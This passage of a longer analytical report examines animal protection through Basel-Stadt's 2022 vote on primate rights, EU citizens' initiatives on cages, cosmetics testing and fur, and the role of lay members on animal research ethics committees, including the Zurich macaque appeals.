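Three days before the vote, *Swiss region votes on giving primates fundamental rights* (Pedrero, 2022) reported two concerns from the zoo. Fabia Wyss, a zoo vet, said that under a right to life, putting a dying primate to sleep would place her "beyond the law", while letting it suffer would also make her culpable. Olivier Pagan, a member of the zoo's board, feared that "unqualified lawyers" might replace biologists and keepers in judging the animals' welfare.

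These fears were exaggerated, but they had some basis. The Federal Supreme Court had ruled out any direct effect on the zoo but left open the possibility of an indirect one. The cantonal government thought the canton might have to pass a law forbidding private institutions to kill primates, but conceded that federal law could prevent this. Tier im Recht replied that a right to life should allow euthanasia in cases of severe suffering. Glaser and Lehner point out that even the human right to life has exceptions.

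The government had less primate research to defend than in earlier decades. In the late 1980s, the drug companies Ciba, Roche and Sandoz kept more than 1,000 monkeys in the canton for experiments, some of which caused severe suffering. Novartis closed its primate facility in 2016, and Roche stopped keeping primates at the end of 2018. The government admitted that the initiative would have no immediate effect on research but said that researchers might need primates again. The drug industry also opposed the initiative.

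The authorities told voters that the clause would change nothing for primates and also that it could endanger the zoo, research and human dignity. These claims are compatible only if the danger lay in the precedent the clause would set. The government did call the initiative a "problematic signal" that might lead people to question the keeping of animals in general.

The cantonal parliament voted 55 to 25 to recommend rejecting the initiative. The Social Democrats and the Greens were among the parties that supported it, according to Sentience's *Cantonal initiative “Basic rights for primates”*. There was no counter-proposal, because the government believed that federal law left the canton no room to strengthen ordinary welfare rules for primates. This meant that voters who wanted stricter rules but not rights again had no such option on the ballot.

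### Three votes in one canton

The official results in Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022) and *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 25. September 2022* (2022) allow a comparison of how the canton voted on three animal proposals. The table shows the percentage who voted Yes. The primate count included no Swiss citizens living abroad, so the cantonal figures for the other two votes also exclude them. Including them makes little difference, as the Yes vote would then be 20.0 per cent for the experiments ban and 55.2 per cent for the factory farming initiative.

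| Place | Primate rights, February | Ban on experiments, February | Factory farming, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Basel | 27.0 | 20.5 | 57.2 |
| Riehen | 15.8 | 15.2 | 43.2 |
| Bettingen | 11.7 | 11.8 | 35.8 |
| Whole canton | 25.3 | 19.7 | 55.1 |
| Switzerland | – | 20.9 | 37.1 |

Sentience complained that the national ban, which was on the ballot the same day and which nobody expected to pass, had made people more critical of the primate initiative. Nobody can test that, but the primate initiative won 2,614 more Yes votes than the ban among the same residents, so at least that many people supported the initiative but not the ban. Blank ballots were also about twice as common on the primate question (2,301 against 1,179), perhaps because more people had no opinion on it.

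The difference in turnout can't explain much of the 30-point gap between primates and farm animals. Among residents, turnout was 56 per cent in September, five points higher than in February. That produced 5,344 more ballots, but the factory farming initiative won 18,992 more Yes votes than primate rights had. Even if every additional voter had supported it, they would account for little more than a quarter of the increase. Some February voters were presumably replaced by others in September, but an enormous number would have had to be replaced to explain the gap. The gap was at least 24 points in each of the canton's three municipalities.

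### Why hens and pigs but not apes?

Basel-Stadt's voters are unlikely to have refused primates rights out of greater sympathy for farm animals. In the 2010 Swiss survey that Crettaz von Roten cites, far fewer people accepted experiments on monkeys than on mice, and in Britain fewer accepted research on great apes than on pigs. If voters had considered only their sympathy for each animal, primates should have done at least as well at the ballot as hens.

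Cost alone would also have predicted more support for the primate clause than for the factory farming initiative, because the clause would have cost almost nothing while the initiative would probably have raised food prices. But Basel-Stadt is a city with hardly any farms, so most of the people whose work the farming initiative would have changed lived elsewhere. The zoo and the drug companies are local, and many residents visit the zoo or work for the companies.

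The national vote on banning animal experiments offers a rough check on whether the drug industry influenced voters. The canton's support for the ban was a point below the national figure, while its support for the national initiative on farm animals was 18 points above. This is what one would expect if people in Basel were protecting their main industry. But party advice could also explain the difference, since Basel is a left-leaning city and the left-wing parties supported the farming initiative and mostly opposed the ban. Party advice explains the primate result less well, because the Social Democrats and the Greens supported that initiative and still only a quarter of voters did.

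The form of protection probably mattered most. A majority in Basel-Stadt supported the factory farming initiative, even though it referred to animal dignity and an entitlement not to live in factory farming. In practice, that entitlement would have meant better barns, and farmers could still have kept and killed animals. The primate clause offered a right to life but no standards of care. In 2010, Swiss voters had heavily rejected a proposal to provide lawyers for abused animals, which also concerned animals' legal position and would have cost little.

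Some voters may have rejected the clause because they thought rights for animals went too far, and others because it would not have bound anyone who kept primates and so did too little. The canton's booklet included both arguments. Without a survey, nobody can say how many people each one persuaded. Someone who voted No because the clause did too little might have supported a ban on harmful experiments on monkeys.

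### Knowing that an animal feels and giving it a right

The cantonal government wrote that it could understand the wish to improve the legal position of animals that resemble humans in various ways, and it did not deny that primates suffer. The dispute was about whether to address that suffering through welfare law or fundamental rights.

Welfare law allows a painful experiment on a monkey if the expected benefits are judged to outweigh the harm. The constitutional clause on the dignity of living beings similarly lets sufficiently strong human interests override an animal's dignity. A fundamental right would have been harder to override. According to Tier im Recht, the canton could have interfered with a primate's right only if the interference had a legal basis, protected a public interest or someone else's basic rights, and was proportionate. It could never have infringed the core of the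 right. Someone could also have gone to court on the animal's behalf.

A person can therefore be certain that monkeys feel pain and still vote No. They may think that careful weighing protects monkeys well enough, or that only humans can hold rights. One reader who commented on Steiner's article wrote that cruelty to animals had no place in the modern world, but that legal rights went much too far because rights bring duties. Another asked why a chimpanzee should deserve more respect than a pig. Neither objection depends on doubting that the animals feel, though a few comments from readers living abroad are weak evidence of what Basel's voters thought.

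By February 2023, Basel Zoo had killed a four-day-old orangutan whose mother, Revital, had died unexpectedly. The Jane Goodall Institute France (2023) condemned the killing as unnecessary and argued that orangutans raised by hand can live in groups. A law concerned only with suffering provides little basis for objecting to a painless killing, whereas a right to life requires a justification for the killing itself. But the clause that voters had rejected a year earlier would not have directly bound the zoo.

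## What have European petitions on cages and cosmetics testing achieved?

Citizens of the European Union can only ask for a change in the law on animals, whereas Swiss voters can force one. EU citizens have used large petitions to ask for an end to animal experiments, cages on farms, animal tests linked to cosmetics, and fur farming. None has yet produced the law its organisers wanted. The petition against cages came closest, winning a promise of legislation in 2021. In November 2026, a court ruled that the European Commission had broken EU law by missing its own deadline and not setting a new one.

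### How a European Citizens' Initiative works

*From Petition to Policy* (Brandt, 2026) describes the procedure. A committee of at least seven EU citizens from seven member states registers a proposal with the Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can refuse only if the proposal lies outside the EU's powers or violates EU values. The organisers then have 12 months to collect a million signatures, on paper or online, including a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. The minimum is higher for countries with more seats in the European Parliament. National authorities check the signatures.

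The organisers then meet the Commission and present their case at a public hearing in the Parliament. Finally, the Commission publishes a reply that explains what it will do and why. In a case about a petition against funding embryo research, the EU's highest court held that the Commission must engage with a petition and give its reasons, but may still decide not to propose a law. If it does propose one, the Parliament and the national governments must agree to it.

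### The promise to end cages

The Commission registered "End the Cage Age" in 2018. The petition asked for a ban on cages for laying hens, rabbits, quail, ducks, geese, and young and breeding chickens. It also asked to ban individual calf pens and the narrow stalls and crates that confine sows, including while they give birth. EU law has banned bare "battery" cages for hens since 2012 but still allows "enriched" cages, in which hens can perch and scratch.

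The organisers of the petition against cage farming submitted 1,397,113 verified signatures in October 2020, according to the European Commission's page *End the Cage Age*. They had reached the minimum number of signatures in 18 countries. In June 2021 the European Parliament backed the petition and called for an end to cage farming by 2027.

On 30 June 2021, the European Commission replied in *European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) "End the Cage Age"* (2021) that it would propose a law by the end of 2023 to phase out and finally prohibit cages for every animal on the petition's list. The length of the transition would depend on scientific opinions from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), a public consultation and an assessment of the likely costs and benefits. The Commission also promised to examine whether the law could take effect from 2027.

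### The missed deadline and the court case

In November 2023 the citizens' committee asked the Commission to confirm its plans and give a new date. The Commission made no proposal by the end of the year. In February 2024 it replied that it still intended to act but needed more preparation and consultation, particularly with farmers. It gave no date and refused to let the committee see its file on the petition. The committee sued the Commission in March.

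At a hearing in March 2026, the Commission argued that its timeline was indicative, not binding, according to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, disagreed on 25 November. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), a press release on the judgment, explains that the Commission must keep its timeline up to date as long as it still intends to act. Without a current timeline, the Parliament cannot assess progress and citizens cannot join the debate on an informed basis.

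The committee lost its claim for access to the file because the judges held that the right it relied on does not cover the preparation of general measures such as a new law. Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, thinks the committee would probably have won if it had used the EU's rules on public access to documents instead. Either side can still appeal on points of law.

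The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. Gabriela Kubíková, quoted in The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), notes that the court did not order the Commission to ban cages. The Commission must give a timeline only while it intends to act, so it could end that duty by openly abandoning the plan.

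### Where the cage proposals stand in December 2026

The Commission has split the single law it promised into parts. In March 2025 the commissioner for animal welfare, Olivér Várhelyi, announced a "sector-by-sector approach", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission commits to presenting proposals by 2026*. In its livestock strategy of July 2026, the Commission said it intends to propose new rules for laying hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by the second quarter of 2027. It gave no date for the rest, and Compassion in World Farming complains in *It's time to end cages* that calves, rabbits and other caged birds "are still waiting". The date for pigs also looks uncertain, since the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy found no mention of the revision in the Commission's work programme for 2027.

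The proposal for hens should appear on 9 December, almost three years late. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) summarises a draft that leaked in November. New and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect. Existing farms would have 12 years, so the last cages could remain until 2040 if the law took effect in 2028. About 135 million hens, just over a third of the EU's flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025. The draft would also stop hatcheries from routinely killing male chicks and require imported poultry products to meet comparable standards.

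The EU also allowed twelve years for ending battery cages, under a law it adopted in 1999. Olga Kikou of the citizens' committee replies that nearly two-thirds of the egg industry is already cage-free, and asks how long sows would have to wait if hens must wait until 2040. By her figures, more than 90 per cent of sows give birth in cages. The draft may still change, and the law that the Parliament and national governments finally agree may differ from it.

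### Cosmetics testing and chemical safety law

"Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics", a petition with more than 1.2 million signatures, arose from a conflict between two EU laws. The Cosmetics Regulation bans animal tests on cosmetics and their ingredients, but REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires manufacturers to show their substances are safe, including for factory workers and the environment. The European Chemicals Agency can therefore demand an animal test of a sunscreen ingredient under REACH, even though the company may not test it on animals to prove it is safe on the skin. One manufacturer had challenged such demands in two court cases.

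The organisers wanted a binding plan to end animal testing. In July 2023 the Commission refused to propose new legislation. According to Brandt, it said that existing law covered the field and that it was too early to revise the rules while the two cases were pending. It offered a non-binding roadmap, more research money and talks with the groups concerned. The General Court dismissed both of the manufacturer's challenges that November, so the conflict that had prompted the petition remained.

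In June 2026, the European Commission published its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments*, which covers 15 areas of law, including pesticides, food additives and many medicines, and lists 22 actions. The potential effect is large because laboratories in the EU used more than 15 million animals in tests for regulators between 2015 and 2023, almost 40 per cent of them to assess the safety of chemicals.

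In its roadmap, the Commission aims to end these tests "at the earliest opportunity" but sets no year. Any replacement must protect people and the environment as well as the current tests do. Scientists have developed such replacements for skin allergy tests, where they understand the biology well. Harm from repeated doses and harm to reproduction are much harder to predict without animals, and the Commission expects to need a new way of judging safety before it can drop those tests. It will hold a conference by 2029 to review progress. On REACH, it promises only stronger efforts to ensure that animal tests are accepted as a last resort, so the agency could still demand one for a cosmetic ingredient.

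### Stop Vivisection and Fur Free Europe

"Stop Vivisection", launched in 2012, collected about 1.17 million signatures to repeal the directive on animal research and ban animal experiments. The Commission refused, saying that the directive already aims to replace animal experiments once science allows. It promised stricter use of the three Rs and held a scientific conference in 2016, but did not change the directive. Eight years after that refusal, the Commission gave the organisers of the cosmetics petition a similar answer, with a longer list of actions.

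"Fur Free Europe" asked for a ban on fur farming and on the sale of farmed fur. In 2023 the Commission put off its decision until March 2026 and set out several steps, including an EFSA opinion on the welfare of mink, foxes, raccoon dogs and chinchillas, which came out in July 2025. Meanwhile, animal organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies, that the Commission had held three closed workshops with the fur industry while ignoring their requests for a meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman takes Commission to task over fur farming initiative*.

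### Sentience in the petitions and the replies

Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union recognises animals as sentient beings and therefore requires the EU and its members to pay full regard to their welfare when making policy on farming, research and several other matters. They must also respect national customs, including religious rites and cultural traditions. The article does not ban any particular practice.

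The Commission cited the treaty's recognition of sentience in both its reply on cages and its roadmap on chemicals, but did not treat sentience as a sufficient reason for a ban. The petition on cages stated that they cause "great suffering", and the Commission did not dispute this. The petition did not argue that hens or rabbits can feel.

The Commission asked EFSA the narrower question of how cages and other systems affect each kind of animal. In 2022 and 2023, EFSA answered it for all the animals on the petition's list. Its opinions can show how cages harm a rabbit, but not how much farmers or shoppers should pay to prevent that harm. The Commission planned to decide that by weighing the benefits to animals against the needs of farmers, trade and the environment.

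A lack of scientific evidence does not seem to explain the delay. According to the European Parliament (2024), EFSA had published its opinions by January 2024, and the Commission told the Parliament that it needed to consult further on costs and the length of the transition. At the court hearing two years later, the Commission did not claim to need more research.

In the chemicals roadmap, the Commission says laboratories should first replace "more sentient beings", such as vertebrates past the earliest stages of life, and leave invertebrates and early embryos for later. It also counts switching to species that may feel less pain as an improvement. The evidence on sentience therefore affects the order of the reforms more than whether they happen.

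### What a million signatures show

The signatures cannot show how widely the public supports a petition, although the Commission wrote in its roadmap that the cosmetics petition had demonstrated "strong support from the general public". The EU has about 450 million people, and roughly 0.3 per cent of them signed even the larger petition against cages. Signers choose themselves, and well-organised groups are better at finding them. More than 250 organisations and businesses backed "Stop Vivisection", for example. Brandt adds that organisers can collect most of their signatures in a few countries and still pass the national minimums.

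People can also sign a petition without giving anything up or having any contact with the other side. The text on cages described them as "unnecessary" because better systems were viable. There was evidence for this, including a study for the Parliament that found cage-free egg farming economically similar to farming with enriched cages. But the text did not mention that many farmers would need new buildings and equipment. The organisers raised the need for help with the transition only later, in their meeting with the Commission and at the hearing.

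Eurobarometer, the Commission's opinion survey, is a better guide because it questions samples chosen to resemble each country's population. Scoop's *Citizens Committee weighs up legal options to deliver EU cages ban* (2023), a press release from the campaign, reports that 89 per cent of respondents in a poll published in October 2023 wanted the EU to stop farm animals being kept in individual cages. This is strong evidence that the organisers' concern is widely shared, but weaker evidence of support for their full list of demands. Hens in enriched cages live in groups, so a respondent who thought only of sows and calves could agree without having a view on hens.

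For an earlier Eurobarometer, which the Commission cited in its reply on cages, interviewers questioned about 27,700 people face to face in late 2015. Fifty-nine per cent said they would pay more for products from farms with better animal welfare, but 35 per cent would pay at most 5 per cent more. Eggs would cost consumers only about 0.5 per cent more, according to an estimate in the leaked draft on hens, which is well within that limit. People often spend less in shops than they tell interviewers they would, but the difference may hardly matter when the price increase is so small.

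The Swiss factory farming initiative lost its early majority during the referendum campaign. Signatures and surveys do not show whether support for the European petitions would survive a similar campaign. The petitions have never been put to a public vote, and EU law does not provide for one.

### Promises without law, or a place on the agenda?

Critics say these petitions produce promises instead of laws. Alberto Alemanno, whose organisation represented an animal welfare group in the cages case, calls "End the Cage Age" the only initiative ever to win a full commitment from the Commission, and says the Commission then broke it (The Good Lobby's *Court hearing puts EU participatory democracy on trial*). Other petitioners have also had setbacks after a favourable reply. In 2023 the Commission told the organisers of a petition to protect bees that a law on pesticides was already on its way,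 but the Commission's president withdrew the proposal in February 2024.

Brandt accepts much of this criticism but argues that petitions can still influence what the EU works on. A petition for a human right to water did not secure that right, but it helped to keep water services out of a 2014 law on public contracts. The Commission refused to ban the weedkiller glyphosate, but the petition against it led to a law that made food safety assessments more open. Brandt also defends some of the Commission's caution, because the Commission has to consider people who lack the money or organisation to run their own petition.

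In these cases, petitioners tended to succeed when they asked for something close to what the Commission was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the petition against cages achieved. In May 2020, months before the organisers handed in their signatures, the Commission promised to revise its animal welfare laws by the end of 2023. Austria and Luxembourg had banned enriched cages for hens, and Germany, Czechia and Slovakia had set dates to follow. The Commission might therefore have proposed to end cages for hens without the petition. But the petition had been public since 2018 and may have influenced the 2020 plan. It is also the most likely reason why the Commission's promise on cages covered quail, ducks and geese, which had no specific EU welfare law.

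The court ruling is easier to credit to the petition, because the judges based the duty to update the timeline on the regulation that governs citizens' initiatives. The Commission therefore has this duty to petitioners, but not to everyone relying on an ordinary policy plan. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy warns that the ruling may make the Commission more reluctant to give dates, or to promise laws at all, when it answers the next petition.

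## What do lay members contribute to animal research ethics committees?

Lay members of animal research ethics committees review each experiment in detail before it starts, but they seem to stop very few. Scientists often outnumber them, and discussion tends to shift from whether a study should happen to how to reduce harm to the animals. In Zurich, a right of appeal has given outnumbered members influence that they did not have through voting, although the people who hold that right are specialists.

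### Who sits on the committees

Before an experiment starts, researchers describe what they will do to the animals, how many they need and what they hope to learn. Reviewers in the European Union must also assess the experiment's design, but US committees don't have to judge the science unless it affects the animals' welfare, as Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025) explain in *How animal ethics committees make decisions*.

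Membership rules differ just as much. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) sets out the US rules and compares them with those in Sweden and Australia. *Emotions and Ethical Decision-Making in Animal Ethics Committees* (Tjärnström, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes the Swedish system in detail. The Swiss row is based on a 2021 report to the Zurich parliament, *Beschluss des Kantonsrates über die parlamentarische Initiative KR-Nr. 230/2018* (Kantonsrat Zürich).

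| Country | What the committee does | Places for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Advises the laboratory; the Home Office grants licences | Official guidance encourages lay and independent members |
| United States | Approves or rejects the institution's own projects | At least one member with no tie to the institution; publicly funded research also needs a non-scientist |
| Sweden | Decides for a region | Six lay members alongside six scientific ones |
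| Australia | Approves or rejects projects | At least a third must be independent lay people and animal welfare members |
| Switzerland | Advises the cantonal veterinary office on experiments that burden the animals | Animal protection organisations have representatives; in Zurich they propose three of at most 11 members |

EU law requires scientists and animal welfare experts but no lay people, so Sweden goes well beyond what it has to do.

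Lay, independent and animal protection members are easy to confuse. A university's lawyer can be a lay member without being independent of the university. A retired chemist from another town is independent but not lay, and a vet nominated by an animal charity may be neither impartial nor lay. US institutions can appoint one outsider who is not a scientist to fill two required roles.

In Zurich, every member of the animal research committee in 2021 had a university degree, and the parliamentary report describes even the three from animal protection organisations as specialists. In *Tierversuchskommission (Amtsdauer 2023–2027, Ersatzwahl)* (2026), the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, the cantonal government, appointed a lawyer proposed by a federation of animal protection groups. Such members bring an outside view, but they do not represent ordinary voters well.

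Lay members in Sweden also differ in their views, depending on who nominated them. Political parties nominate four of the six on each committee, and animal welfare or animal rights organisations nominate two. In the survey by Tjärnström and colleagues, the political nominees empathised most with patients, while those from animal organisations empathised most with the animals. Milford and colleagues describe another Swedish study, of 47 members, in which researchers and animal welfare members were more willing than political nominees to use more animals if each one suffered less.

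### Do committees agree with one another?

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested whether two US committees would reach the same decision about the same experiment. Fifty committees supplied 150 recently reviewed applications, and the researchers sent each to a randomly chosen second committee. The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. In most cases where one committee rejected an application, the other approved it. Reviewers also judged 61 per cent of the applications to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

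Hansen and colleagues report that the committees in this study had approved 98 per cent of their own institutions' applications. If that rate held for the sample, the first committees had refused only about three of the 150, too few to tell whether committees agree about what to refuse. It is more worrying that nearly all applications were approved when most drew criticism. Part of this contrast may have a harmless explanation, because a local committee can question the applicant and knows the laboratory. But its members are also the applicant's colleagues, which may make them more lenient.

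Hansen and colleagues obtained the 2010 membership lists of the animal research ethics committees at 21 of the 25 institutions that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The average committee had 23 members. Animal researchers made up 67 per cent, vets 15 per cent, people with no tie to the institution 10 per cent and other non-scientists 8 per cent. Animal researchers chaired 93 per cent of the committees. At the University of Pittsburgh, 30 of 37 members were animal researchers. One university listed no unaffiliated member, although the rules require one.

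Two of the three researchers worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, but the figures come from lists that the institutions filed with the government. The study is limited because Hansen and colleagues did not test whether committees with more outsiders reject more experiments, and they studied only large institutions.

Refusals are rare in Zurich too. The canton's health minister, Natalie Rickli, told its parliament that the veterinary office had refused no applications in 2021, and about 550 decisions are made each year, according to Kantonsrat Zürich's *Bewilligungsverfahren in Tierversuchen* (2022). Tjärnström and colleagues report that Swedish committees received an average of 954 applications a year between 2013 and 2017, but they do not report how many failed.

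A low refusal rate is weak evidence that committees do nothing. Researchers may drop a plan they expect the committee to refuse, or rewrite it when members object. Tjärnström and colleagues cite earlier work that found Swedish committees had improved experimental standards and the animals' care. So the changes members obtain may be a better measure of their influence than the applications they refuse.

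### From whether to how

Most of those changes concern refinement, which means making an experiment less harmful. Milford and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of committees, published between 2012 and 2024, half of them from the United States. Committees discussed refinement most and replacement least. They talked more about harm to the animals than about the benefits of the research, and seldom weighed one against the other in any depth. Some members said they had been told to set aside a study's social value and concentrate on reducing harm.

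Members do not always notice the imbalance. In one US survey, they said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to using animals, but analyses of applications, decisions and transcripts found that committees discussed alternatives only occasionally. The transcripts covered 87 discussions by ten US committees. Swedish committees gave vague reasons in their decision documents, so an outsider could not tell how they had weighed harm against benefit.

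Committees have good practical reasons for drifting towards refinement. Vets on the committee know about pain relief and housing, and can propose improvements that a researcher can adopt the next week. Replacing animals requires knowledge of methods the applicant may never have used. EU law provides a detailed scheme for grading harm but none for grading benefits. Review usually comes after a funder has approved the project, so members may feel that somebody else has already decided it is worth doing.

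Refinement matters a great deal for the animals, since better anaesthesia reduces a monkey's suffering whether or not anyone has debated the purpose of the study. But a lay member who joined to ask whether an experiment is justified may spend the meeting discussing cage design. People with experience of the Swedish system told Tjärnström and colleagues in interviews that discussions ended up being more about technical improvements than ethics.

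*How ignoring the harm of killing undermines the ethical legitimacy*, a case study from Switzerland, argues that Swiss law does not recognise most of the harms of killing an animal, so reviewers cannot count them in the weighing. A Swiss commission member who shared the concern about killing raised in the 2013 British dialogue could ask for a gentler method, but could hardly refuse approval because the animal would die.

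*Approved Ambiguities* (2025) graded 44 Swedish applications on the information they gave reviewers about harm, benefit and the three Rs. This is useful because committee members cannot weigh a benefit that the applicant has not described, but it does not show what lay members thought of the applications.

*A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools* (Azilagbetor, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 published tools for weighing harm against benefit. Some score harm and benefit, and others guide a discussion. Azilagbetor and colleagues prefer discussion, because scores can make a moral judgment look like a calculation. They concede that discussion can be inconsistent and hard for outsiders to follow. It also favours confident speakers, while a checklist at least ensures that a committee gets to the question about purpose.

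### How lay members lose influence

The best evidence on how members feel about their role comes from a 2013 survey of Swedish committee members by Tjärnström and colleagues. Seventy-four members gave usable answers, about 46 per cent of those who received the invitation. They rated the climate of discussion and whether they were listened to, taken seriously and able to affect the outcome. The four ratings added up to a score between 4 and 20. The median score was 19 among researchers and 11 among lay members from animal organisations. Eighty-two per cent of researchers but 25 per cent of these lay members thought the committee considered everything relevant.

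People who often lose votes may blame the discussion, and members with a grievance may have been more eager to answer. Even so, the gap is large for a country that gives lay people half the ordinary seats. Those seats go to different kinds of lay people, and members from animal organisations fill only two of the 12, so reserving more seats for lay people would not necessarily add more members who side with the animals.

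Technical language also puts lay members at a disadvantage. Swedish interviewees said members needed a certain level of knowledge or education before others considered them credible. Several feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "too emotional" if they relied on anything but hard facts. The lay members who felt most emotionally involved also felt least influential. Failing to answer a statistical argument can discredit a member's objection to the purpose of a study, even when that objection is sound.

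Canadian committees show a similar pattern. According to Hansen and colleagues, Schuppli and Fraser argued that a large majority of researchers and staff can lead to groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Tjärnström and colleagues report that Schuppli found through interviews that several community representatives were intimidated or felt like outsiders. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reports that hierarchies among members also shaped Swedish meetings. Group pressure affected the British dialogues too, but those participants met for only a day or two, while committee members have to work with the same colleagues every month.

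In a US survey in Milford and colleagues' review, some members said that vets and scientists had too much influence and that chairs gave most weight to the vets. In the transcripts, however, scientists made most of the comments only because there were so many of them. Per person, vets and chairs spoke most, and scientists spoke less than other members did. Outsiders on those committees may therefore have had a fair chance to talk but little chance of winning a vote.

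Sweden's committees handled 954 applications a year, or roughly a dozen per committee at each monthly meeting. A panel of three to six members reaches a preliminary decision on each application before the full committee discusses it, so most members first debate a case after colleagues have taken a position. If the papers arrive late, a lay member who has to look up the terms is at a greater disadvantage than a scientist who already knows them.

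Lay members can still do some things better than experts, such as judging whether the public will understand a plain-language summary. If an intelligent outsider can't follow it, the public won't either, and the applicant should rewrite it. Because lay members don't share the field's assumptions, they may also ask why the research question needs an answer, or why answering it requires a monkey. Tjärnström and colleagues note that review can make researchers reflect on work whose ethical problems they no longer see. These benefits are plausible, but their size is unknown because none of the studies compared summaries or experiments from committees with and without lay members.

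In *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* (Ormandy, Weary and colleagues, 2019), 11 specialists from seven countries recommended more community members and less institutional influence over appointments. One participant thought diverse views mattered more than the number of community members. The Swedish results support this, although a lone dissenter with a distinctive view is still outvoted.

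### The Zurich macaques

In January 2006 two researchers in Zurich applied to study how the visual system learns. They planned to operate on four rhesus macaques, fixing a holder to each skull and inserting a chamber for electrodes. After 3 to 12 months of training, the monkeys would spend about a year in experimental sessions, most lasting two and a half to three hours. Each monkey's head would be locked in place while it looked at two vertical lines and pulled a lever to indicate whether the lower one was to the left or right of the upper one. It would get a few drops of diluted juice for each correct answer.

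On those days the monkeys would have no free access to water, to give them a reason to cooperate. Some hours later, staff would give extra fluid to any animal that had not earned enough. After one and a half to two years, the researchers would kill each monkey to find out exactly where the electrodes had been.

The cantonal commission obtained three expert opinions and recommended refusal. The veterinary office approved the experiment anyway, with conditions. The commission and six of its members appealed to the canton's health department, which revoked the licence in February 2007. The researchers then lost in the cantonal administrative court and, on 7 October 2009, in the Federal Supreme Court.

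In the federal court case *BGE 135 II 405* (Bundesgericht, 2009), researchers argued that basic knowledge was enough to justify an experiment and that reviewers had no right to ask about later medical use. The judges replied that the constitution protects both research and animals and gives neither priority, and that if any gain in knowledge were enough, there would be nothing to weigh. The researchers had also raised medical use themselves by saying they hoped their findings would improve the rehabilitation of stroke patients.

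Next, the judges weighed the benefit. Two of the experts supported the project and expected it to add considerably to knowledge, but they considered the benefit to patients extremely uncertain, and the researchers' own statements were consistent with this. The judges therefore rated the overall benefit as fairly low. They also refused to count the possible benefits of the larger research programme that included the experiment.

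On the other side, they accepted the health department's view that the harm rated 3, or possibly 2, on a scale from 0 to 3. Specialists disagreed about whether the restraint and long periods of concentration justified the highest grade.

The experiment's high harm and low benefit did not settle the case, because the judges could not put numbers on them and subtract one from the other. In ruling against the experiment, the judges also considered how close monkeys are to humans, both genetically and in their senses. They relied as well on the constitutional clause on the dignity of living beings, which voters had accepted seventeen years earlier. They held that this dignity requires people to judge other creatures, in some respects, as they would judge humans, though it is not equal to human dignity. According to NZZ's *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* (2009), the commission had used animal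 dignity as an argument for the first time in this dispute.

The reasoning resembles that of the British dialogue participants who turned against Huntington's research on monkeys because the benefit was so distant. But the Zurich case was not a victory of lay people over scientists, because the commission as a whole had also recommended refusal and the veterinary office overruled it. If animal protection groups proposed three members then, as they do now, at least three of the six who appealed held other seats.

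The same court upheld the ban on a second experiment, which studied circuits in the brain's outer layer. The members had challenged only its use of monkeys, not its use of rats and cats, according to Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich's *VB.2007.00157* (2008). The two Zurich universities feared for the city's standing in research. Tages-Anzeiger's *Affenversuche definitiv verboten* (2009) reported that the institute had no monkey experiments left, partly because another researcher had moved an unchallenged experiment to Göttingen in Germany. The rulings stopped two experiments in Zurich but did not ban research on primates.

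### What a right of appeal adds to a vote

Zurich lets any three commission members appeal against a licence, even if the majority supports it. No other canton does this, according to KKT's *Argumentarium gegen die parlamentarische Initiative KR-Nr. 230/2018 betreffend Bewilligungsverfahren in Tierversuchen* (2020), a defence of the rule by a federation of animal protection groups. Campaigners originally wanted animal protection organisations to have the right to sue. Industry and researchers worried about confidentiality, so the government gave the right to commission members, who must keep applications secret. Voters approved this right in 1991 as part of the law that created the canton's animal lawyer.

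On a committee of 11, three members lose any vote in which the other eight agree. On appeal their number no longer matters, because the authority hearing the case decides whether the licence is lawful. KKT adds that a researcher can challenge a refusal but an animal can't challenge an approval. An official who wants to avoid a challenge therefore has a reason to approve doubtful cases, unless someone can appeal approvals on the animals' behalf.

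In 2018, four members appealed against licences for two experiments on zebra finches, and the veterinary office withdrew the licences before any court had ruled. In 2022, the administrative court made such challenges easier in another finch case. It held that objectors need only make a plausible case that a gentler method exists, as University of Zurich's *What do the Courts say?* explains. The licence applicant must then show why that method would not work, which helps members who lack the resources to prove a technical point.

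A minority's appeal can also fail. *VB.2016.00042* (Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich, 2017) records that the commission voted 7 to 4 for another monkey experiment in 2014, and that the three members proposed by animal protection organisations appealed. The court ruled for the researchers in 2017, after the dispute had delayed their work for years and cost almost 500,000 francs. But KKT reports that the judges criticised the commission for failing to give comprehensible reasons on several important points, which the vote alone would not have exposed.

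That delay prompted a proposal to abolish the minority's right to appeal. The University of Zurich warned of enormous costs and said research might move to countries that treat animals worse. But the veterinary office counted only 12 appeals in about 11,000 decisions over 20 years. A minority of committee members had brought six of them, the majority had brought one, and applicants had brought five. In January 2022 the cantonal parliament voted 159 to 5 to keep the right. Some members of parliament who had supported the proposal changed their minds after hearing how rarely anyone used the right.

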